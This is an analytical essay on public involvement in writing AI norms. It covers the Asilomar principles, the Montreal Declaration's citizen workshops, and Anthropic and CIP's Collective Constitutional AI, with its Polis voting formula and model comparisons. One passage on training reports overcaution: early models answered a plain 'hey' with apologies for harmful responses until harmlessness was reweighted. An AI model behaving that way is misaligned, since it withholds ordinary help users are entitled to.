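# Public participation in writing AI norms, from the Montreal Declaration to alignment assemblies

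## The argument that expert-drafted AI norms lack a democratic mandate

Norms for artificial intelligence are written principles about how people should build AI systems and how those systems should behave. Some are advice to researchers and legislators, while others are used directly to train commercial models. Many are expert-drafted, meaning that researchers, companies or invited specialists wrote and approved them. Since 2018, a smaller number of projects have asked the public to help. The University of Montreal consulted citizens on its Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI in 2018. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that designs new ways of governing technology, began a series of public consultations on AI in 2023. In one of them, it worked with the AI company Anthropic to train a model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had chosen.

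The organisers of these projects think that experts alone lack a democratic mandate to write AI norms. A democratic mandate is authority to decide that comes from the people affected, through a procedure they can recognise as theirs. A set of principles can have or lack this mandate regardless of its quality.

### How the Asilomar principles came about

The Asilomar AI Principles are a clear example of what the advocates object to. They came out of a January 2017 conference in California, one of the "invite-only conferences with AI experts" described on the *Asilomar AI Principles* page of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director took part, put the attendance at 150. According to Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, the guests were AI researchers from universities and companies,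 along with leading figures in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. Attendees included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and people from the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Conn mentions nobody whose role was to represent the general public.

In *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), staff of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describe several rounds of drafting. Before the meeting, they collected views from existing reports and distilled them into a list of principles, which they revised heavily after surveying the attendees. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, added principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. FLI then polled all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants, or about 135 people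 if all 150 answered.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stated a modest aim for its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which was to discern "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". A 90% vote is decent evidence of that vision, at least for the part of the community that FLI invited, but it is little evidence of anyone else's views. FLI's account includes no step at which people outside the meeting approved the text. Yet the last principle is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should serve only "widely shared ethical ideals", and the drafters' procedure gave them no way to find out which ideals those are.

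### Participation, procedure and results

Legitimacy gives people subject to a norm reason to accept it even when they disagree with its content. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, builds on the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's 1999 distinction between input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation in the process that led to the rule, and output legitimacy comes from the rule solving the problem. Schmidt adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on how well the process runs in between, in particular on whether decision-makers are accountable, open about what they do and willing to consult. She relates the three to Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input is "of" and "by", output is "for", and throughput is government *with* the people.

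The Asilomar principles went through repeated rounds of feedback and had to meet a high bar for agreement, which counts as good procedure among those present. The principles may well be sensible, but the wider public had almost no input. Schmidt (2019) argues in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* that throughput, the quality of the process, is indispensable but no substitute for public input or effective results. On that view, Asilomar's good procedure cannot make up for the lack of public input.

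Schmidt and Scharpf were writing about the European Union. Scharpf concluded that the EU had to rely mainly on output legitimacy because Europeans lacked the collective identity that makes input legitimacy meaningful. The problem is greater for AI norms, because the people whom AI affects have even less of a common political identity. Anyone who claims a public mandate for an AI norm therefore has to say which public they mean.

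Five steps are enough to compare Asilomar with the participatory projects. At each of them somebody exercises power.

| Step | What somebody has to settle | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Who takes part | FLI invited about 150 people |
| Question | What they discuss, and from which starting text | FLI distilled a draft from existing reports |
| Combination | How many views become one result | A poll of attendees, with at least 90% support for each principle |
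| Translation | How the result becomes a usable norm | Almost nothing left to do, since attendees voted on the wording itself |
| Uptake | What those who receive the result do with it, and whom it then binds | Voluntary signatures, later a resolution in California |

Participatory projects differ from Asilomar most visibly in how they choose participants, but they also differ from one another. Public deliberation is discussion in which ordinary people learn about a question, hear other views and give reasons before they judge. In a citizens' assembly, which is a formal version of this, organisers choose people by lot to mirror a population, brief them, and ask them to deliberate and make recommendations. "Alignment assembly" is CIP's own term for a process that gathers public input on a specific decision about AI, usually with a partner that can act on that input. It need not involve a lottery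 or long discussion, so evidence about citizens' assemblies does not necessarily apply to it.

### The advocates' argument

CIP made its case in two places. One is an essay that announced its first assemblies, the Collective Intelligence Project's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. The other is a whitepaper in which the Collective Intelligence Project set out its programme. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher who worked on the Montreal Declaration, defended citizen consultation before the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons, in testimony available on openparliament.ca. The most careful version belongs to Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). None of them states the whole argument in one place, but together it runs roughly like this:

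1. AI affects nearly everyone.
2. A small group of people currently decides how it develops.
3. Norms for AI involve choices between values on which reasonable people disagree, and expertise does not settle those choices.
4. Where reasonable people disagree about values, nobody may simply impose their own. The norms have to come from a procedure that those affected could accept as fair.
5. So experts cannot give AI norms a mandate by themselves, and the people affected must take part in writing them.

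The first premise comes from Dilhac, who told the committee that AI concerns everyone, so everyone must have an opportunity to speak about its deployment. The second comes from CIP's whitepaper, which argues that the early course of a transformative technology depends on a small proportion of the people it affects, working from "a fairly narrow set of priors and assumptions". The essay identifies this group as AI labs, the companies that supply them with hardware and computing, investors, and policymakers.

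CIP does not discuss expert statements, but it objects to the whole default arrangement in which technologists build, investors steer and regulators limit the damage. Regulators, however, answer to elected governments, and CIP itself calls policymakers "democratically accountable". It criticises them because policy moves slowly and has coarse tools. A reader could accept this criticism of how well policy works without believing that anyone lacks a mandate.

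The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth premises, which Gabriel defends at length. He borrows John Rawls's "fact of reasonable pluralism", the idea that people hold different beliefs about value and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view. Even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, they could not persuade everyone of it, and building it into powerful AI would impose it on those who disagreed. Gabriel thinks this could end in domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles instead of searching for the correct morality.

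Gabriel considers the possible defence that experts already agree on AI norms, but doubts that the agreement goes very deep. Jobin and colleagues (2019) analysed 84 AI ethics documents and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. But "fairness" can mean only that a system is free of bias, or it can also cover who gains and who loses from the technology, and these meanings lead to quite different systems. The largest share of the documents came from companies and private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

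Premise 4 supports the conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Gabriel describes three fair ways of choosing principles, and only the third requires the public to take part. The first is to find principles that different cultures already support, such as human rights. The second is to work out what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, which a philosopher can do alone. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting and discussion.

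Gabriel argues that even when a principle is justified, a democratic process can add evidence that people have actively endorsed it. He thinks this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be. Weaker forms of AI may not need such backing, in his view, but systems that make decisions at a national or international scale may. A later paper, *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021), ties the legitimacy of AI principles to prior recognition of a right "to speak about and influence these matters". On this reading, the Asilomar principles could be fair and well justified and still lack a mandate.

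Dilhac also argued that participation is necessary, though not sufficient, to sustain public trust. This prediction about attitudes should be kept separate from the argument about authority, because people may trust or distrust a norm whether or not it has a democratic mandate.

### Experts know things the public does not

Most people cannot judge how hard it would be to control an AI system that improves itself, while the Asilomar guests could at least argue about it competently. Dilhac accepts that experts have a role in clarifying the issues, setting the conditions for a rational debate, and then designing solutions with citizens.

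Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can learn from a briefing. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, collects it in a symposium on her book *Open Democracy*. In a randomised trial by Carman and colleagues (2015), deliberating about health care increased participants' knowledge of the evidence. Another study found that an Irish citizens' assembly deliberated better about abortion than a parliamentary committee did. Christopher Achen, a political scientist at Princeton, is unconvinced, and in the same symposium he cites decades of research that found groupthink and other irrationality in juries and other groups, even among highly trained professionals. If he is right, AI researchers at a conference are prone to the same irrationality.

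The stronger reply is that many of the questions are not technical. Expertise helps with the Asilomar principle that calls for strict safety measures on AI that can rapidly improve or copy itself. But another principle rules out uses of personal data that "unreasonably curtail" people's liberty, and a computer scientist has no special knowledge of what is unreasonable. Even the signatories disagreed about priorities. FLI's page on the drafting quotes two computer scientists on the principle against assuming upper limits to AI. Dan Weld agreed with it but found it a distraction from nearer problems such as job loss, while Roman Yampolskiy took it as a reason to prepare for AI of maximal capability.

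However, facts and values are hard to separate completely. Whoever writes the briefing decides which facts participants hear, so experts can keep considerable influence over the question even without a vote.

### A statement that binds nobody

The Asilomar principles carry no penalties and anyone can ignore them, so they arguably need a mandate no more than a newspaper column does.

The advocates reply that such statements go on to shape laws and products. There is some evidence of this for the Asilomar AI Principles, but it is thin. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among the endorsers. California's legislature also endorsed the principles, in a 2018 resolution that passed both houses with no votes against. When a nearly identical resolution came up five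 years later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested in *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) that using the principles in decisions on matters such as facial recognition could help protect Californians, but noted that they are not legally binding. Neither document identifies a law or product that would have been different without the principles.

The California vote also gives some support to defenders of expert-drafted norms. Elected legislators endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles, which is more democratic backing than most expert statements get. But they represented only one state, and they voted on a list that the conference had already finished.

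Dilhac describes the Montreal Declaration as non-binding, so if non-binding statements need no mandate, it didn't need one either. He defends the consultation partly because he wants the declaration to guide later legislation and industrial standards. This focus on later use seems right. A text that a company uses to train a widely used model needs much more authority than a list that people may sign or ignore, because users live with the result whether or not they agreed to it.

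### Nobody authorised the sample either

If a company replaced its experts with 1,000 randomly chosen citizens, the rest of the public would not have chosen those citizens and could not remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont is a leading proponent of this objection, which she raises against citizens' assemblies in general.

Lafont's central idea in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) is blind deference. People defer blindly if they have no reason to expect someone else's decision to match the one they would make themselves, given the relevant information. Voters who choose a party they broadly agree with are not blind in this sense, even if they know little about policy. But people who accept whatever the majority of a random sample decides defer blindly, because the sample mirrors the population and so includes both people who share their values and people who do not. Unless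 the sample is unanimous, they have no more reason to identify with its majority than with its minority. Lafont adds that agreeing to defer does not make the arrangement democratic, just as citizens who authorise a dictator do not live in a democracy merely because they could later revoke the decision.

Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide, but favours using them to inform debate among citizens at large. Her argument cannot be used to defend Asilomar, because she also rejects rule by the knowledgeable, and for the same reason: those who must obey a rule are owed a justification that engages with their own views.

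Landemore takes nearly the opposite view of selection by lot. She would give random samples of citizens the power to make laws, and she argues in reply to critics that these samples are more likely than elected politicians to reflect what the population wants. She notes that elected chambers contain far too many wealthy, urban, educated men. Achen objects that real assemblies are not random samples. About 80% of the people drawn for Iceland's assembly declined, as did more than 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. In British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands, well-educated people had more than double their proportionate share of seats. Landemore concedes that few people accept, but says that quotas, payment and childcare correct much of the skew.

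Lafont's objection would apply even to a perfect sample, because it concerns authority rather than statistics. Landemore concedes more of this than her reputation suggests, since she holds that her system is legitimate only if it includes moments of "mass authorization" by referendum, in which everyone can vote. Neither the Montreal workshops nor CIP's assemblies were authorised by referendum. Landemore has since addressed AI directly in a 2026 proposal with Audrey Tang, but by her own standard a sample that a university or company convenes for itself still lacks public authorisation. Such a sample can provide good evidence of what people would accept after thinking about a question, but everyone who did not take part still has to be persuaded.

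## How the Montreal Declaration was written with citizens

The Université de Montréal published the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence on 4 December 2018. It consists of ten ethical principles for people who build, use or regulate AI, followed by policy recommendations. Experts wrote a draft, then citizens, stakeholders (such as unions, companies and professional associations) and more experts revised it together, a method the organisers called co-construction. On the Declaration's website, the organisers said they aimed to develop recommendations with "strong democratic legitimacy".

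### The first draft and the people who came to discuss it

Most of what is known about the process comes from the people who ran it. Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, were its scientific co-directors and wrote the report on its method. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018) names nine people who wrote the first draft. They included several philosophers, a law professor, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had also attended the Asilomar conference, and Joëlle Pineau, who taught at McGill University and directed Facebook's AI lab in Montreal.

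The university presented this draft on 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum of experts. It had one sentence each on well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The sentence on democracy asked that AI encourage informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate. The drafters kept the text simple and uncontroversial so that the public could interpret and complete it. However, this also gave participants little to reject, since hardly anyone is against justice or well-being.

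About fifteen workshops followed. The Montréal Declaration's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* dates them from February to April 2018. They began with about thirty students at a winter school and continued with eight "citizen cafés" in public libraries, two day-long workshops and two sessions of an undergraduate course at the university.

University departments and research centres used their networks to recruit people who worked with AI. The organisers sought the general public through social media and their partners' websites, but the libraries' own local recruitment mattered most. The organisers did not choose participants by lot. Men and women came in nearly equal numbers, but a large majority of participants had studied beyond secondary school and were between 19 and 34 years old.

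The organisers report that more than 500 "citizens, experts and stakeholders" took part, but Dilhac and Abrassart do not say how many were ordinary citizens. Their chart of participants' sex covers only 227 people, less than half of the total.

### What happened at a session

A library café lasted three hours and was open to anyone. After a half-hour introduction to AI and its ethics, people split into small groups, each with a facilitator and a short story about AI in Quebec in 2025. They spent an hour discussing the ethical issues in the story. Then they wrote the front page of a newspaper from 2020, announcing a measure that Quebec had supposedly just taken. In an ordinary "world café" people move between tables, but here they stayed at one so that they could discuss the issues in more depth.

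The day-long workshops, in Montreal and Quebec City, brought citizens together with experts and stakeholders. Participants spent the morning identifying issues for 2025 and the afternoon recommending measures for 2018–2020, such as regulations, quality labels or research programmes.

Researchers and doctoral students wrote all eighteen scenarios. The library participants also received a booklet with the draft principles, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations. The organisers therefore had fairly tight control over the question, though they did consider how a story can steer a discussion. For example, their scenario on self-driving cars was about who gets to use the street, because they found the usual puzzle of whom a car should hit in an accident too narrow.

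One of the education scenarios is set on 28 August 2025, the first day of term. Carmen, a primary-school teacher, hands out electronic bracelets that connect her pupils to AlterEgo, an AI teaching assistant. AlterEgo uses the bracelets and the pupils' tablets to detect stress, wandering attention and changes in reading speed. It identifies children who are struggling, suggests exercises for each and recommends cutting parts of a lesson that don't work. The year before, Carmen had noticed one boy's learning difficulties very late, so the system has an obvious use. But it also assesses the children almost continuously, and one father asks whether it will mark the exams too.

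Each person in a group generally wrote issues on sticky notes, the group discussed them and linked them to the draft principles, and then everyone voted with coloured stickers to pick two or three priorities. The groups had five to eight people, according to the Montréal Declaration website, which also describes the discussion at one AlterEgo table. Participants asked how long the school had been collecting data, who could see it, and whether a child would have to live with the same profile throughout school. They saw a real risk of discrimination. They chose to propose training in digital literacy so that teachers, pupils and parents would understand the possible consequences of using the data.

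This proposal falls well short of addressing the worry behind it, because training helps a parent understand a child's profile but doesn't limit who sees it. Other groups made bolder proposals. One that discussed a smart refrigerator wanted to nationalise AI and make computer scientists civil servants.

### From 45 tables to ten principles

In June 2018 the Déclaration de Montréal (2018) team published a report on the deliberations, which covered 45 tables and 190 agreed proposals. Thirty-four tables wanted legal measures, 29 wanted training, and 26 wanted particular bodies or officials to oversee AI. The report's counts show that all three ideas came up in every sector, but they do not support its claim that all the tables agreed on them. Only one of the nine education tables, for instance, proposed an oversight body or official.

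The report also gives the number of tables that treated each draft value as a priority, and includes suggestions for new principles based on the discussions. Comparing the report with the final list gives some idea of where the changes came from.

| Draft value, 2017 | Tables that made it a priority (of 45) | Final principle, 2018 | Where the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 29 | Responsibility | No change of name |
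| Autonomy | 26 | Respect for autonomy | New wording only |
| Privacy | 25 | Privacy and intimacy | New wording only |
| Well-being | 23 | Well-being | No change of name |
| Knowledge | 21 | No principle of its own | Unclear |
| Justice | 21 | Equity; diversity and inclusion | Workshops |
| Democracy | 16 | Democratic participation | New wording only |
| None | – | Prudence | Workshops |
| None | – | Sustainable development | Workshops |
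| None | – | Solidarity | Unclear |

Four of the ten final principles therefore came from the workshops. Participants had used "justice" to mean both avoiding discrimination and sharing the benefits of AI fairly, so the June report suggested splitting it in two. Prudence came from doubts about whether the data and algorithms were reliable. The environmental principle came from concerns such as how much energy data storage uses. A fifth suggestion, transparency, meant that people should be able to understand an algorithm's decision and act on it, but it did not become a separate principle.

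The origin of the solidarity principle is harder to trace, since it is not among the new principles suggested in the June report. The team held more sessions that autumn, including a workshop in Paris and a session with about 50 union officials and employees, and also met European advisory groups on AI ethics. The idea could have come from any of these or from the drafting committee.

The committee clearly considered more than how many tables prioritized each principle. Democracy stayed on the list with the support of the fewest tables, while knowledge lost its place even though as many tables prioritized it as justice. Dilhac and Abrassart write that there is no ready-made formula for selecting principles, and that the choice reflected what people had said along with a concern for coverage, balance and coherence. Committees of experts then wrote the recommendations, which the two directors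 describe as faithful to the workshops' proposals. This is a sensible way to produce a readable document, but it made the citizens' influence depend on the committee's judgement. A participant whose idea was dropped could not point to any rule or vote that had decided the matter.

The organisers' summary of what participants wanted also became milder between June and December. In June, the Déclaration de Montréal report said that most participants wanted a human to have the final decision, whatever the application. By December, Dilhac and Abrassart had limited this to cases where fundamental interests are at stake. The June report also said that a large majority wanted to prevent monopolies and perhaps limit companies' influence "by more coercive and legalistic measures". The December summary keeps the aim but omits the measures. Someone who read only the December version would therefore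 get a milder impression of what participants wanted in the spring workshops. The autumn sessions may account for these changes, and nothing suggests that anyone on the committee asked for them on a company's behalf.

### How democratic the process was

Some people doubted the organisers' claim at the time. Besides the workshops, the team collected about 80 replies to an online questionnaire and 15 written submissions. One submission, by Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, warned that the Declaration was drifting towards technocracy and was not really democratic, according to the Déclaration de Montréal report. Dilhac and Abrassart claim "strong" democratic legitimacy in their summary, but in their chapter on method they say only that co-construction gives the recommendations "a certain" democratic legitimacy, which is much easier to defend.

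The first problem is who took part. An open invitation is fair in that it turns nobody away, but it mostly attracts people who are already interested and have a free afternoon. One of the organisers' examples suggests that this affected the results. Two philosophy students ran some looser two-hour discussions outside the libraries, including one at the Maison d'Haïti, where secondary-school students and retired people from the Saint-Michel neighbourhood discussed the smart refrigerator scenario. They talked about cooking as something people do for one another, with a "touch of love" that a machine might take away. No other group discussing that scenario had raised this. More sessions like this one might well have brought up other issues that the young and well-educated majority of participants had missed.

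Some tables had hardly any ordinary citizens. Dilhac and Abrassart describe two groups in detail, and the one on AI and jobs had nearly ten researchers and other experts but only one citizen, who had already been to a library workshop. The June report nevertheless presents the tables' priorities in general as those of "citizens".

A bigger problem is who wrote the Declaration. According to the Montréal Declaration website, all nine people who wrote the first draft were also on the fourteen-member scientific team of the committee that developed it. The site's long list of contributors describes only one person simply as a citizen, and that person helped to run the workshops. Pineau's place on the team matters because the principles are addressed to companies like Facebook, her employer. Her membership does not show that she influenced the text in Facebook's favour, but organisers who claim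 a public mandate have more reason than an ordinary expert panel to avoid raising this question.

The organisers reply that co-construction was never supposed to exclude experts. The website describes it as bringing together "expert perspective and citizen experience". Dilhac and Abrassart say that the experts did not intend to write a framework that citizens would merely approve. They give the example of a medical app that uses personal data without consent but cures serious illnesses more effectively, and argue that society as a whole should decide whether well-being or consent comes first. The experts also took part in the workshops as citizens, partly to correct their overconfidence.

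This is a good answer to the objection that experts should have stayed away, but a weaker one to the complaint that they wrote both the first and final texts. It also has ethicists tell participants which of their arguments are mistaken or biased, which gives the ethicists a lot of influence over a discussion about values.

Dilhac and Abrassart's second argument is about accuracy and comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three people will be right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. This requires that each person is right more often than not and that people judge independently. People who discuss a question no longer judge it independently, but Dilhac and Abrassart think that discussion helps them to be right more often than not by making them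 better informed. Since very large groups cannot deliberate properly, the two held many small sessions.

The argument does not fit the Declaration very well. Condorcet's result is about majority votes on questions that have a correct answer, and no majority vote settled the ten principles. If the choice between well-being and consent is a choice between values, it is also unclear what would count as a correct answer. The case for the workshops is stronger if it rests on people's right to a say in rules that affect them, but then it matters even more that the participants' role ended before experts wrote the final text.

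The project also set up an evaluation of its process and impact, led by Lise Gauvin, dean of the university's School of Public Health. The evaluation was not external, since the same university had launched the Declaration.

### Signatures and influence

The Declaration was open for anyone to sign. An undated presentation by the Déclaration de Montréal team lists 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations as signatories. The Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, also undated, lists 306 organisations, including private companies from Belgium and Canada and a research centre in Hong Kong. The best-known names on the Declaration's site include the City of Montreal, the AI research institute Mila and the Autorité des marchés financiers, Quebec's financial regulator.

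Far more people have signed the Declaration than attended the workshops, so its support extends beyond the participants. But signing is a weak form of authorisation, because only people who already agree sign, they can only accept the finished text, and nobody counts those who read it and decide not to sign. The regulator's signature may be the most important, because the regulator has power over other organisations, but signing a non-binding text does not oblige it to change any rule.

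The Declaration was still used as a reference in Quebec more than five years after its publication. *Action IA (2024)*, the summary of an industry day on responsible AI held on 4 June 2024, includes a talk on how to put the Declaration into practice. The talk is evidence that companies and researchers are still interested in the Declaration, but it doesn't show that the Declaration has changed a law or a product.

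## How a public vote became training rules for an AI model

In Montreal, a committee decided which of the participants' ideas went into the Declaration, and no vote or formula bound its decisions. In 2023, Anthropic and CIP tried a more mechanical method in an alignment assembly called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. The organisers used a formula to pick the most widely supported rules, then fine-tuned a language model on the result, which means they further trained a model that could already write. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues say they believe this was the first time anyone had fine-tuned a language model on publicly sourced rules.

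The formula left many decisions to the organisers. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* describes them in unusual detail, including one that the team thought was probably a mistake.

### Who voted, and on what

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which the company's tools did not track. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, participants were often confused and wrote off-topic or nonsensical statements.

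Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of a product requires much less interest than reading and talking about the technology. The sample therefore represents Americans who were already following AI, and it may differ from the general population in ways that matching by age or income cannot correct.

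The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements. They had to vote on 30 statements, or on all available statements if there were fewer, before they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 "seed" statements as examples of suitable statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used for its model Claude. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That is about 38 votes each, although Huang and colleagues give the average as 34.

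CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria set in advance, and kept 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful content, but also statements it considered technically infeasible or irrelevant to a model's values. One of these was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. Infeasibility is a reasonable ground for removal, but removing this statement kept a real question about surveillance out of the results.

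Huang and colleagues think the seed statements are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. This answers the worry that the seeds influenced what people wrote, but the seeds could also be voted into the constitution themselves. Nine of the 21 reappear in the final public constitution, some merged with other statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own principles. One is the human rights principle that Anthropic gives as its first example of overlap between the two constitutions. Participants voted for it but did not come up with it independently.

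### How Polis measures agreement

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups, or sets of people who vote alike. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe the steps in *Polis* (2021). The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Nobody votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal components analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to place participants on a two-dimensional map, where people with similar votes are close together. Finally, it tries grouping people on the map into two, three, four or five clusters and keeps the number that separates them most cleanly. In this case it found two groups.

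The organisers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the levels of agreement in all the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here *s* is a statement, *G* is the set of opinion groups, and *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with *s*. Polis estimates *P* by adding 1 to the group's agree votes on the statement and dividing by the group's total votes on it plus 2. Passes count towards the total, so they lower the score. A score of 1 would mean that everybody agrees, and a score near 0 means that almost nobody in at least one group agrees.

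The cut-off for the public constitution was 0.723. The examples in this table are invented and leave out the small adjustment of 1 and 2.

| Invented example | Overall agreement | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, with 86% agreement in each | 86% | 0.74 | Passes |
| 95% agreement in a group with 80% of voters, 30% in the other | 82% | 0.285 | Fails |
| Three groups, with 86% agreement in each | 86% | 0.64 | Fails |
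| Two groups, with 90% agreement in each; the same minority dissents in both | 90% | 0.81 | Passes |

In the second example, four fifths of voters support the statement, but the smaller group can still block it. This partly answers *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis which objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection holds in the fourth example, where a minority spread across both groups has no veto, however strongly its members feel, because Polis protects only groups that it detects from voting patterns. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) similarly points out that methods that reward agreement across groups typically lack theoretical guarantees. It proposes an algorithm that guarantees proportional representation instead.

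The third example is awkward because only the number of groups has changed, not anyone's level of agreement. With two equally favourable groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach the cut-off of 0.723, but with three it needs about 90%. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the number of groups depends partly on the software. Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, and it starts each new calculation from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, he got the same number in only 70 of 112 conversations, and usually a larger number in the rest. He does not claim that his numbers are more correct. For the public constitution, a third group would probably have lowered the cut-off along with the scores, because the organisers chose the cut-off to include a certain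 quantity of ideas rather than fixing a score. But a third group could have changed the ranking, and so which statements got in.

*Community by Design* (2025) says the GAC captures "a crucial goal" but is "largely ad hoc". That seems fair, since one could just as well score a statement by its agreement in the least favourable group, which would give 0.86 in both the first and third examples. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary produced with a different voting method than by the one from Polis.

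### From statements to training rules

The organisers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and used that number as the limit for the public one, adding the highest-scoring public statements until they reached it. They wanted the two texts to be comparable and feared that training might fail on a constitution of very different length or density.

The resulting cut-off was close to the median score. The median statement scored 0.70, which means about 84% agreement in each group if both were equally favourable, compared with 85% at the cut-off. If all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average. With 70 votes from each group, the standard error of a score near the cut-off would be about 0.05, about twice the distance from the cut-off to the median. Many statements just above and below the cut-off therefore had practically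 the same support. Huang and colleagues mention that they could have matched the number of principles instead of ideas, or kept every statement and given the popular ones more weight in training.

Next, three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four, for example. This stopped repetition from giving an idea extra weight, but it also meant that a concern many people had raised counted no more than any other, such as the request for an AI with "the least jealousy towards humans". Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have better preserved majority opinion and says it is not sure it made the right choice. Its own constitution contains repetition, with the word "harmless" appearing six times.

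The team then reworded each statement to begin "Choose the response that...", as the training method required. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which changes little. But the participants' statement that AI should never control humans became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". This turned a ban into a comparison, so a bad response can still be chosen if the alternative is worse. The final text, published in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, has 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution.

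Constitutional AI uses such a text in two stages. First, the chatbot revises its own responses using the principles, and developers train it on the revised versions. Then a grader model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Developers use these choices to train a preference model that scores responses, and the chatbot learns through trial and error to produce responses that score highly. People still supply feedback on helpfulness, but the constitution replaces human judgements about harm.

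The team trained a Public model on the public's constitution and a Standard model on Anthropic's. Everything else was identical, including the data, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds. This is a well-controlled comparison of two texts, but it is weaker evidence about the value of public input in general, because the texts also differ in length, repetition and style, and another group of experts might have written something like the public's version.

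The settings that both models shared also affected how they behaved. Early versions of both were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving harmlessness less weight relative to helpfulness. The researchers did not ask the participants how cautious the models should be, although this is one of the main value judgements in designing a chatbot. They also used the same prompts for both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

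### How the two models differed

The researchers found roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the constitutions. The public's text puts more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. The models performed very similarly on most tests.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
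| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as an Elo score from human ratings | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as an Elo score from human ratings | 0 | 22 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | Less biased on all nine dimensions | More biased on all nine |
| OpinionQA (similarity to Americans' survey answers) | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher |

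The clearest difference is in bias. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The Public model did so less for all nine characteristics tested, and the improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". The comparison covers only one final model per constitution, so it does not show how much the gap would vary if the team repeated the training.

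On OpinionQA, the model gave answers less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, even though it was trained on Americans' rules. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality, whereas survey respondents usually give one. This explanation is plausible. Representing the public can mean sharing people's opinions or behaving as they want, and participants were describing how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Apparently many did not want one that shared their politics.

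Reports disagree on whether the models were equally harmless. Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference, and its December 2023 policy memo, *Collective Constitutional AI*, describes the models as equally harmless. Huang and colleagues later reported that the 22-point gap was only just statistically significant. Their text calls the measure harmlessness, but their table labels it "harmfulness", and they interpret the result as people finding the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. Most likely, raters found the Standard model slightly more harmless. That difference favours Anthropic's constitution, but it is small in practice, since a 22-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 53% of comparisons.

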